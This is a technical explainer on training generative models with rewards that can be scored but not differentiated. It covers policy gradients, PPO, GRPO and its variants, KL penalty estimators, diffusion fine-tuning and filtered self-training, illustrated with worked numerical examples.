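# Training generative models on rewards that can be scored but not differentiated

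## The problem: a score without a gradient

A generator, or generative model, is a model that produces outputs such as text, images or molecules by sampling. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2024) defines it as a model that mimics the unknown distribution from which a set of observations came. People who use generators often want outputs that do more than resemble the data. A mathematician wants a proof that a checker accepts, and a chemist wants a molecule that does well in an assay. In both cases a finished output can be scored, so the obvious approach is to train the generator to get higher scores.

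Neural networks learn by following gradients. A gradient lists how much a quantity would change if each parameter of the network changed slightly. Many useful scores can be computed for a finished output but give no gradient. Such a score is called a black-box reward, and several families of methods train generators on these rewards.

### What ordinary training optimises

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along a whole output y of T tokens gives the probability of that output:

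π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The decoder distribution gives the probability of every possible output for a prompt, and the model generates text by sampling from it one token at a time.

Maximum likelihood training uses a dataset of prompts with reference outputs. It adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the references more probable by minimising the sum of −log π over the reference tokens (logarithms are natural throughout). This doesn't require sampling from the model. The reference tokens are constants and the loss varies smoothly with the probabilities, so backpropagation, the standard routine for computing gradients through a network, can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, train on an approximation to the same objective.

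This loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the reference, so it is unaffected by how the model spreads the remaining probability over wrong outputs. *GROOT* (Hashimoto and Raman, 2022) gives an example from online shopping where that spread should matter. A model has to label the brand, product and price in the query "black & decker blender under 100". Labelling "black" as a colour is a worse mistake than leaving the brand unlabelled, because the shop may then show only black blenders.

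Their reward scores the two mistakes differently. It is four times precision, plus recall. Recall is the share of true labels found, and precision is the number of right labels minus twice the number of wrong ones, divided by all labels given. A perfect answer scores 5. The colour mistake has two right labels and one wrong, so its precision is 0, its recall 2/3 and its reward 0.67. Leaving the brand out gives precision 1, recall 2/3 and reward 4.67. Suppose two models each give the correct labelling probability 0.6, and the first gives the remaining 0.4 to the colour mistake while the second gives it to the omission. Both have a likelihood loss of −log 0.6 = 0.51, but the first has an average reward of 3.27 and the second 4.87.

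This problem predates current language models. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) points out that researchers trained translation systems to predict the next word but judged them on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a whole translation shares with a reference. It also describes a second mismatch, exposure bias, which arises because the model always continues a correct prefix in training but continues its own output, including its mistakes, in use. For images, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) observes that likelihood is a poor proxy for visual quality, and that pursuing it more strictly often makes the pictures worse.

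Training a model to match a dataset ensures a good score only if the match is perfect and the data already contain what the user wants. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, among imperfect models, one with a better likelihood can give worse results when one draws many answers and keeps the best. Black and colleagues use file size as an example of something the data lack. Captions rarely mention it, so no amount of captioned training data teaches a model to produce small files on request.

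### The objective

The alternative is to optimise the score itself, averaged over what the model actually produces:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], with x drawn from the prompts and y drawn from π(· | x)

R is the reward and E is the average. Unlike in maximum likelihood, where y came from a dataset, y here comes from the model, so changing θ changes which outputs get scored. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) find the same form of problem in finance and in the study of queues, and they explicitly allow for a cost function when only its output can be observed. It is easy to estimate J by drawing some outputs, scoring them and taking the mean, but estimating its gradient is hard.

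Using J as the objective is also a choice. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, J is the model's average success rate over prompts. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for averaging the logarithm of the success rate instead, and regard expected reward as a workaround. The logarithm weights each prompt's gradient by one over its success rate, so a prompt the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, while a prompt it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. With either objective, R is still a proxy for what the user wants, and training can keep raising R after quality stops improving, which is called over-optimisation.

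### Two obstacles

Backpropagating from the score to the parameters requires knowing how the score changes with the output and how the output changes with the parameters, and either can be unavailable.

The first link is missing when the reward program has no useful derivative. Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal mathematics, either accepts a proof or rejects it. A small change to the proof either leaves the verdict the same, which gives a derivative of zero, or makes it jump. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, is computed from counts, so it changes in steps. The size of an image file in bytes also changes in steps. A human rating comes from a person, so there is no program to differentiate. Practical rewards often mix several such parts. For example, *Learning to Present* (2026), a paper on generating slides, combines parsing of web-page code, calls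 to an outside language model that acts as judge, and yes-or-no rule checks.

A differentiable substitute can sometimes provide the missing gradient. Common software libraries for JPEG, the image compression format, are not differentiable, but *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes a rewrite of the JPEG algorithm that is. Similarly, a network trained on human ratings can replace the raters, and Black and colleagues use one trained on 176,000 ratings of images. The gradient is only as good as the substitute it comes from, however, and there is no known differentiable substitute for a proof checker that is as natural as these.

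The second link is missing when the output consists of discrete tokens, even if the reward is a smooth neural network. Suppose a model gives "red" probability 0.60 and "blue" 0.40, and the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and emits "red" if it is below 0.60. Now suppose a small change to the parameters raises the probability of "red" to 0.601. For almost every random number, the same word comes out, so the reward doesn't change. For the few between 0.600 and 0.601, the word switches from "blue" to "red". Either way, there is no small change in the output that could be traced back to the parameters.

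In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) study a differentiable loss with a random choice among n options. The expected loss does have a gradient, which is the sum over the options of each option's loss times the rate at which its probability changes. Computing it exactly takes n evaluations of the loss, which is already a lot of computation for one choice when the loss is a large network. It is infeasible for whole texts, since the vocabulary of 10,000 words that Ranzato and colleagues take as typical gives 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences.

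Some substitutes need less computation. The straight-through estimator samples a token as usual but computes gradients as if the sampling step had passed its input along unchanged. The Gumbel-softmax estimator replaces the hard choice with a soft mixture of options when computing gradients. Both are biased, meaning that their gradient estimates are wrong even on average. For image generators that work in discrete tokens, *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proposes a soft mixture of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a network. All of these methods address the sampling step but still need the derivative of the reward, so they don't work with a proof checker, which has no derivative.

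Continuous outputs escape the second obstacle. An image generator can treat its random noise as a fixed input, and the pixels then vary smoothly with the parameters. That leaves four combinations:

| | Reward has a gradient | Reward has no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous output** | Backpropagation works: a learned aesthetic score on an image | First obstacle: the byte count of an image file |
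| **Discrete tokens** | Second obstacle: a neural network that scores text | Both obstacles: Lean's verdict on a proof |

A system can have more than one non-differentiable step between the model and the score. In *GDB-Reward* (2026), a language model writes a prompt, a frozen image generator turns the prompt into a graphic design, and an automatic metric scores the design. The prompt is made of discrete tokens, and the paper treats the image generator as non-differentiable too, so the language model receives a single number with no indication of which words contributed to it.

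### A five-output example

A toy problem makes it possible to compare the methods by hand. It comes from Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. For a single prompt there are five possible outputs, of which a checker accepts three. The base model, which is the generator as it stands before reward training starts, gives them these probabilities:

| Output | Base probability | Reward |
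|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.10 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0.22 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0.18 | 1 |
| y₄ | 0.25 | 0 |
| y₅ | 0.25 | 0 |

The expected reward J is 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.50. Moving 0.01 of probability from y₄ to y₁ raises it to 0.51, and moving half as much raises it half as far. J therefore changes smoothly with the probabilities even though every verdict is 0 or 1, and this smoothness makes training possible. The two most probable outputs are both wrong, so a user who always takes the most probable output is always wrong, while one who samples is right half the time.

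With only five possible outputs, we can compute J exactly by summing over them. For a real generator, we have to estimate J from samples, and the estimate can be far off. Four samples from this base model have a one-in-sixteen chance of containing no correct output, in which case all the scores are zero and so is the estimate of J.

### Measuring distance and coverage

Much of the disagreement about these methods concerns how far, and in what way, the trained model departs from some target distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and has two directions:

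Forward KL: KL(target || model) = sum over y of target(y) · log( target(y) / model(y) )

Reverse KL: KL(model || target) = sum over y of model(y) · log( model(y) / target(y) )

The target here is the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to its correct outputs, with probabilities (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Each correct output is twice as probable under the target as under the base model, so the base model's forward KL is log 2, about 0.69. Its reverse KL is infinite because it assigns probability 0.25 to y₄, which has probability zero under the target. For a model that always answers y₂, reverse KL is log(1/0.44), about 0.82, but forward KL is infinite because the model assigns zero probability to y₁ and y₃.

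The two directions of KL divergence penalise opposite faults. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for them. Forward KL is mass-covering because it penalises a model for missing any part of the target, while reverse KL is mode-seeking because it tolerates a model that covers only a few of the target's outputs. Maximum likelihood training minimises forward KL. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives this by showing that the likelihood loss equals the forward KL from data to model plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change.

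The other measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p and the samples are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the five-output example p is 0.5, so pass@1 is 0.50, pass@2 is 0.75 and pass@4 is 0.94. Kruszewski and colleagues use pass@1 to measure precision and pass@256 to measure coverage. Pass@256 suits theorem proving, where one accepted proof among hundreds of attempts is enough.

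On a single prompt, pass@k can rise only when pass@1 rises. Averaged over many prompts, however, two models can have the same pass@1 but different pass@k. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@1 of 0.50 and an average pass@4 of 0.94. A model that always solves one problem and never the other averages 0.50 on both metrics. Pass@k also ignores variety among correct answers, so the model that always outputs y₂ scores 1 at every k.

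### Routes around the missing gradient

Policy-gradient methods sample outputs, score them and use each score as a weight on the gradient of that output's log-probability. The reward is "never differentiated through", as *Learning to Present* puts it. A simpler method keeps the best samples and trains on them by ordinary likelihood. Hashimoto and Raman edit a flawed output into a better one, then train the model to rank the better one higher. Distribution-matching methods specify a target distribution, such as the model restricted to outputs that pass a filter, and train the generator toward it. Evolution strategies add random noise to the parameters and move them toward the noise that scored well. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) estimates the gradient of an image-compressibility reward by scoring slightly altered outputs. *Trust-Region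 Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) freezes the generator and searches for input noise that it turns into a high-scoring image.

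## Estimating the gradient from scored samples

Policy gradients are the standard way to train a language model on a black-box reward. They need only samples and scores, so they work as well with a proof checker as with a neural network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using them at very large scale, on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In the method's basic form, the gradient estimate is unbiased but noisy, so a single estimate can be far from the true gradient. Many of the refinements below accept some bias in exchange for less noise.

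### Deriving the estimate

For one prompt, expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs:

J(θ) = Σ π(y) · R(y)

Only π depends on the parameters. R(y) is a fixed number for each output, however the checker arrives at it, so the gradient passes it by:

∇J = Σ ∇π(y) · R(y)

Sampling from the model can't estimate this sum directly, because the terms aren't weighted by π(y). A rule of calculus supplies the weights. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y). Substituting gives

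∇J = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs. We can estimate it by sampling some outputs, scoring them, computing ∇log π(y) for each by backpropagation, multiplying each gradient by its score, and taking the mean. None of these steps uses a derivative of R. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the computation is the same as in maximum likelihood training, except that the model wrote the text and the score multiplies the gradient.

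The five-output example is small enough to compute the gradient exactly. Suppose the model consists of five adjustable numbers, called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Averaging over the five outputs gives each logit a gradient equal to its output's probability times the difference between that output's reward and J. With a learning rate of 1, each logit changes by that amount.

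| Output | Probability before | Reward minus J | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.106 |
| y₂ | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.248 |
| y₃ | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.199 |
| y₄ | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.223 |
| y₅ | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.223 |

This one step raises expected reward from 0.50 to about 0.554. It also makes the correct output y₂ the most probable of the five, so a user who always takes the most probable output now gets a correct answer instead of a wrong one. The common correct outputs gain more probability than the rare one, an early sign of the loss of variety that reward training tends to cause.

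### Baselines and variance

Real training has to estimate the gradient from samples. Suppose we draw a single output from the base model. If it is y₄, the reward is 0 and so is the estimate, so the model learns nothing from the mistake. If it is y₁, the estimated logit changes are 0.90, −0.22, −0.18, −0.25 and −0.25, which would lower the logits of two correct outputs along with those of the two wrong ones. These single-sample estimates average out to the true gradient, but none of them is close to it.

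The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward:

∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y) ]

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled output. This is because E[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y), the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by b.

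The difference R(y) − b is the advantage. With b = 0.5 in the example, a wrong sample now has an advantage of −0.5, so the update lowers its probability. The variance of the single-sample estimate, summed over the five logits, falls from 0.37 to 0.14. The typical error is still 0.38 (the square root of 0.14), which is larger than the gradient's length of 0.23. Averaging 16 independent samples reduces the error to about 0.09. Much of the work on policy gradients since then has sought better baselines and ways to get more use out of each sample.

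### From REINFORCE to PPO

Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Ranzato and colleagues applied it to whole generated sentences, using scores such as BLEU as the reward. Franceschelli and Musolesi survey later uses, including SeqGAN (2017), which rewarded a text generator for output that a second network classified as real, and CodeRL (2022), which rewarded a code generator for programs that passed unit tests.

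REINFORCE is on-policy: the identity holds only for samples from the current version of the model. After one update the samples are already slightly out of date, which is wasteful when generating them is the expensive part. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes several updates from one batch. For each token it computes the ratio r between the token's probability now and its probability when the model sampled it, and it maximises

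min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here A is the advantage and ε is a small number. If ε is 0.2, clip restricts r to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. At the start r is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Suppose a token had probability 0.50 when sampled and has a positive advantage. Updates raise its probability until it passes 0.60, where the minimum selects the clipped term, which is constant, so the token's gradient becomes zero. For a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the probability falls below 0.40. If other updates have moved a token's probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct it. Clipping biases the estimate, but PPO's users accept the bias because clipping keeps one batch from changing the model too much.

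Standard PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that reads an unfinished output and predicts the final reward. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set out how PPO turns these predictions into advantages. Write V(t) for the critic's prediction before token t. Each token has an error term

δ(t) = reward at t + γ · V(t+1) − V(t)

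and its advantage is δ(t) + γλ · δ(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ(t+2) + …, where γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. With both set to 1, and a reward only at the end, the predictions in between cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(t). With λ at 0 it is just the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next, which is less noisy but inherits every mistake the critic makes. The critic is typically about as large as the generator, so it roughly doubles the memory that training needs.

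### Comparing samples for the same prompt

A baseline that takes less compute comes from comparing several outputs sampled for the same prompt. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the baseline for each output is the mean reward of the others. Suppose one of four samples is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The correct sample has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong sample has an advantage of 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. The gradient estimate stays unbiased because each output's baseline excludes its own reward.

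Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, uses the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (R − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)

Every token in the output gets this same number. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, divides each output's contribution by its length, and in its original form adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes how GRPO computes the advantage as its only real departure from PPO.

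GRPO's estimate is biased in several ways, some much more important than others. Using the group mean as the baseline is, strictly speaking, a source of bias, as Kruszewski and colleagues note, because each output's reward enters its own baseline. But for a group of size G, the group-mean advantage is exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, so with a fixed group size this only rescales the step. In the example with four samples, leave-one-out advantages of 1 and −0.33 become 0.75 and −0.25. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses the full estimator, including the division by the standard deviation, and shows that once the overall scale is removed, the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/G.

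Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, since it changes how much each prompt counts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a group of eight split 7–1. Its standard deviation is 0.33, against 0.50 for a group split 4–4, so the division enlarges its advantages about 1.5 times as much as the even group's. The paper concludes that nearly decided prompts end up with the largest advantages, which is true of the lone wrong answer but not of the group's total. The lone wrong answer gets −2.65, compared with ±1 for each answer in the even group, but the absolute advantages add up to 5.3 in the 7–1 group and 8 in the 4–4 group. Without the division the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so dividing narrows the relative gap between the two prompts but doesn't reverse it.

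One can also regard this bias as a change of objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a result that GRPO with large groups, ignoring clipping, is leave-one-out training on 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the chance of solving the prompt. The derivative of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a prompt with a 1% success rate gets a weight of about 10, compared with 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate. The logarithmic objective that Tajwar and colleagues propose also favours hard prompts, and this is easy to defend. But GRPO's objective also gives a weight of about 10 to prompts the model already solves 99% of the time, and there is little reason to want extra weight on those.

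The length bias is harder to defend. GRPO divides each output's loss by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained this way. That fits the bias, though hard problems could also lead to answers that are both long and wrong.

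Two popular variants correct these faults. DAPO (2025) divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right", 2025) divides by neither the length nor the standard deviation.

| Method | Baseline | Divides by standard deviation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Mean of the other samples | No | No division |
| GRPO | Group mean | Yes | Each output's own length |
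| DAPO | Group mean | Yes | Total tokens in the group |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | No | A constant |

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that Dr. GRPO's gradient is less biased but noisier. The practical difference may be small in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps and changed these choices one at a time. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method. That gap is no larger than the spread between the runs. Eighty steps is too few to show whether a length bias builds up over thousands.

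Practitioners also raise the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, while one at 0.90 can rise to 1. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) both use a higher limit, and *Aryabhata 2* also drops the division by the standard deviation.

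Correcting exactly for stale samples requires weighting each whole output by the product of its token ratios, which can become very large. For example, a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000. PPO and GRPO avoid this by treating each token separately. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) instead uses the geometric mean of the ratios over the output, which is 1.01 in this example. According to *ReSPO* (2026), this makes the correction weaker for longer outputs, so GSPO introduces a length bias of its own.

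None of these corrections helps when every output in a group gets the same score, because all the advantages are then zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. In the five-output example, this happens to one in eight groups of four. For a prompt the model solves 1% of the time, it happens to 92% of groups of eight. Policy gradients can only reinforce outputs that have been sampled, and a peaked model keeps producing similar ones.

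### Images as a sequence of decisions

The derivation requires log π(y), which is easy to compute for text but intractable for a diffusion model, because many denoising paths could have led to the same final image. Black and colleagues' method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a decision. Each step draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution whose centre the network computes, so the step's probability can be calculated exactly and easily. The steps correspond to tokens in text, and the reward for the final image applies to all of them.

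A version of REINFORCE with PPO-style ratios and clipping worked better than the plain version, and both beat reward-weighted regression, which trains the model on its own samples with the ordinary diffusion loss, weighted by reward. The rewards included JPEG file size, with larger files favored in some runs and smaller files in others, and a score for how well a vision-language model's description of the picture matched the prompt. Training on prompts such as animals playing chess improved the match but also pushed the pictures toward a cartoon style, perhaps because such scenes are mostly cartoons in the original training data.

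Many newer image generators use flow-matching models, which usually turn noise into an image along a deterministic path. After the initial noise, there are therefore no random steps whose probabilities training could adjust. Flow-GRPO (2025) replaces the deterministic path with a random one designed to give the same distribution of images, then applies GRPO to groups of images for the same prompt.

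Computing gradients through every step is slow. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, describe an alternative that treats the finished image as a single decision and uses the model's ordinary training loss on that image as a stand-in for its log-probability. They cite reports of training up to about 50 times faster at similar reward and quality, and their own version trained 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO. This approach is close to the reward-weighted regression that did poorly for Black and colleagues. One difference is that the newer methods weight each sample by its advantage, which can be negative, so training can make bad images less likely. The newer methods still use the approximate likelihood that Black and colleagues blamed for their result, so the approximation was probably not the whole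 explanation.

### Estimating the KL penalty

Reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model:

E[ R(y) ] − β · KL(model || base)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL term. Maximising the objective amounts to matching a particular target distribution, but the KL term cannot be computed exactly in practice because it is a sum over all possible texts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the common ways of estimating it from samples often produce the wrong gradient.

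Two estimators are in wide use. With q as the base model's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's, they are

K1 = −log q

K3 = q − 1 − log q

Both estimators give the right KL on average when summed over the tokens of the model's own samples. Many people prefer K3 because it is never negative and tends to be less noisy. A programmer can subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

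These two placements give different gradients. When θ changes, the average of an estimator changes for two reasons: its value on each sample changes, and the model produces different samples. Backpropagating through the loss accounts only for the first effect, and putting the estimate in the reward accounts only for the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero, by the same argument that shows baselines add no bias. K1 is therefore correct in the reward, but in the loss it applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. For K3, neither effect averages to zero, so either placement alone gives the wrong gradient.

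Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics in all four ways.

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **K1** | Correct gradient, stable training | No penalty on average, unstable in many runs |
| **K3** | Wrong gradient, partial or total collapse | Wrong gradient, stable training |

They attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to its high bias and variance. A more specific cause may be that K3 penalizes tokens that training has already made less likely. If the base model gives a token probability 0.50 and training has lowered it to 0.01, K1 is −3.9, and subtracting it from the reward gives a bonus that correctly makes the token more likely again. K3 is 45, so subtracting it penalizes the token and makes it even less likely.

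GRPO popularised putting K3 in the loss. The resulting gradient is that of a forward KL for each token, which is a reasonable penalty though not the intended one, and that may explain why training stays stable. It still did worse than the correct version, which puts K1 in the reward. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored 6% better in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% better on university physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

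A stronger penalty generally lowered the final score, and in a separate experiment on predicting what code does, training with no penalty did best. This helps explain why many recent projects leave the penalty out. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* omits it, as does *Aryabhata 2*, though the latter did so because a second copy of the model didn't fit in the memory of two graphics processors. The penalty was more useful when training ran on stale samples, where runs without it became unstable and both stable configurations in the table helped.

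### What large-scale training uses

DeepSeek still uses GRPO but limits its role, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company first trains separate specialist models with GRPO, for instance in mathematics and programming, then combines more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The new model writes an answer, and training pulls its probabilities at each token toward those of the relevant specialist. This distillation stage replaces the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its previous model. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, also used distillation in *GLM-5* (2026), but to keep earlier skills from fading as the model went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agentic work, then general use.

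For its next model, the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, Z.ai went back to using a critic. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that the model's tasks ran so long that the team divided attempts into pieces, and averaging across the pieces of different attempts no longer worked well. Hou and colleagues, whose method Z.ai used, add that agentic tasks vary enormously in length, and that GRPO can't use a group until its slowest attempt finishes. While the finished attempts wait, training on other data changes the model, so they go stale.

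Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO) takes one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes. The critic supplies the baseline, and SAO updates it twice for every update of the generator. SAO replaces PPO's clipping with a stricter rule that ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, whether its advantage is positive or negative. In the mathematics experiments, the range was 0.7 to 6.

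The published comparison uses a 30-billion-parameter model. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, standard GRPO scored 84.2% before its training collapsed after about 160 steps. GRPO with the stricter rule scored 93.5%, and SAO scored 97.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from discarding stale tokens, while using single attempts with a critic added about four points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, GRPO with the stricter rule scored 27.0% and SAO scored 29.8%. A poor baseline can erase these gains, though. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with a running average of recent rewards for each prompt, the AIME score fell to 79.8%, slightly below the 80.4% the model scored before reinforcement learning.

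The critic also brings back the difficulties that GRPO was meant to avoid. Hou and colleagues had to pretrain it on a large amount of data, and they froze part of the network because its gradients were unstable. *Li²SAO* (2026) treats errors from an untrained critic as the method's central problem.

### How returns grow with compute

There is some evidence that more training of this kind continues to improve models. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2, including a 50% improvement on the company's own coding benchmark, to post-training on the same base model. Caixin Global (2026) reported in August that the company had substantially scaled up post-training. However, post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, so these gains are an upper limit on what the policy gradients contributed.

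Researchers have also fitted curves to performance as a function of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two. The first, from Khatri and colleagues (2025), is S-shaped:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

In the first curve, performance starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling A, C_mid is the compute at which half of the gain has been achieved, and B sets the steepness. The second is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds the same amount. Only the first has a ceiling, but most runs end long before it would show. Both curves fitted the data almost perfectly. Extrapolation is a better test, and the curves extrapolated reliably up to twice the compute for mathematics, but less reliably for coding and planning. These extrapolations are useful for planning the next run, but they provide little evidence about a run a hundred times larger.

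*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute, as they do in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss predicts its pass@1 after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation was stronger at larger reinforcement learning budgets, so more reward training doesn't seem to make up for a weak base model.

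### One score for thousands of tokens

The main weakness of policy gradients is credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an output earned its score. Suppose a model writes a 2,000-token proof that fails because of one false step near the end. GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage, so training makes the sound reasoning less likely along with the error. If a correct answer contains a detour, training reinforces the detour too. Averaging over many samples corrects this, because sound steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Longer outputs need even more samples, since an accept-or-reject verdict contains at most one bit of information however long the proof is. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, lists poor credit assignment among GRPO's main limitations. DDPO has the same problem on a smaller scale in image models,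 where it credits the final score to every denoising step.

A critic can help here as well as with variance. If its prediction of success drops from 0.6 to 0.1 across the false step, the negative advantage falls mostly on that step. In a test by Hou and colleagues, dividing credit more finely worked better. After 400 training steps, the model scored 89.8% on the AIME problems with a critic that assigned a value to each token, compared with 85.8% and 87.3% with two versions that assigned one value to each turn of an agent's work. However, the critic has to judge a half-finished solution, which may be nearly as hard as finishing it.

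On-policy distillation avoids this by giving the model a target at every token. DeepSeek compares the model's and teacher's full distributions over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because scoring only the sampled token made the gradient noisy and training unstable. Distillation requires a teacher that is already good at the task, though, and DeepSeek trains its teachers with GRPO.

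## Imitating the best samples

A simpler alternative to the policy gradient is to sample many outputs, keep the ones that score well, and train on them as if a person had written them. The score only decides which outputs enter the dataset, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. The training is ordinary maximum likelihood, without a critic or clipping, so any code that can fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on a dataset) can do this step.

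*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method is also stable. Each kept output y contributes log π(y) to the objective, which can never rise above zero, so the objective has an upper limit. If we also give wrong outputs a negative weight, each one contributes −log π(y), which has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the output's probability is 0.01 and 13.8 when it is one in a million. If we keep reusing the same batch, training keeps pushing these probabilities down and can wreck the model. The danger is much smaller on-policy, because a model rarely samples outputs that it has made improbable. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, plain REINFORCE made the model much worse as its samples went stale, and PPO stopped improving.

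### One loop, several methods

Researchers have arrived at this loop several times. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal used reward-weighted regression for robot control in 2007, and Black and colleagues later tested it on images. Expert iteration (2017) comes from board games. A tree search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would pick alone, and the network learns to imitate them. For language models, "expert iteration" usually just means repeated sampling, filtering and fine-tuning.

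STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) applies the loop to written reasoning, keeping solutions whose final answer is right. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training, 2023) samples a large batch and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the reward threshold each time. RAFT (Reward-Ranked Fine-Tuning, 2023) works in smaller batches and updates the model after each. STaR restarts from the original model in every round, while RAFT continues from the current one (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

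| Method | What it trains on | Where new samples come from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Every sample, weighted by reward | The improved model |
| Expert iteration | The best results of a search | A search guided by the improved model |
| STaR | One solution per problem, if correct | The improved model |
| ReST | Samples above a rising threshold | The improved model, in large, infrequent batches |
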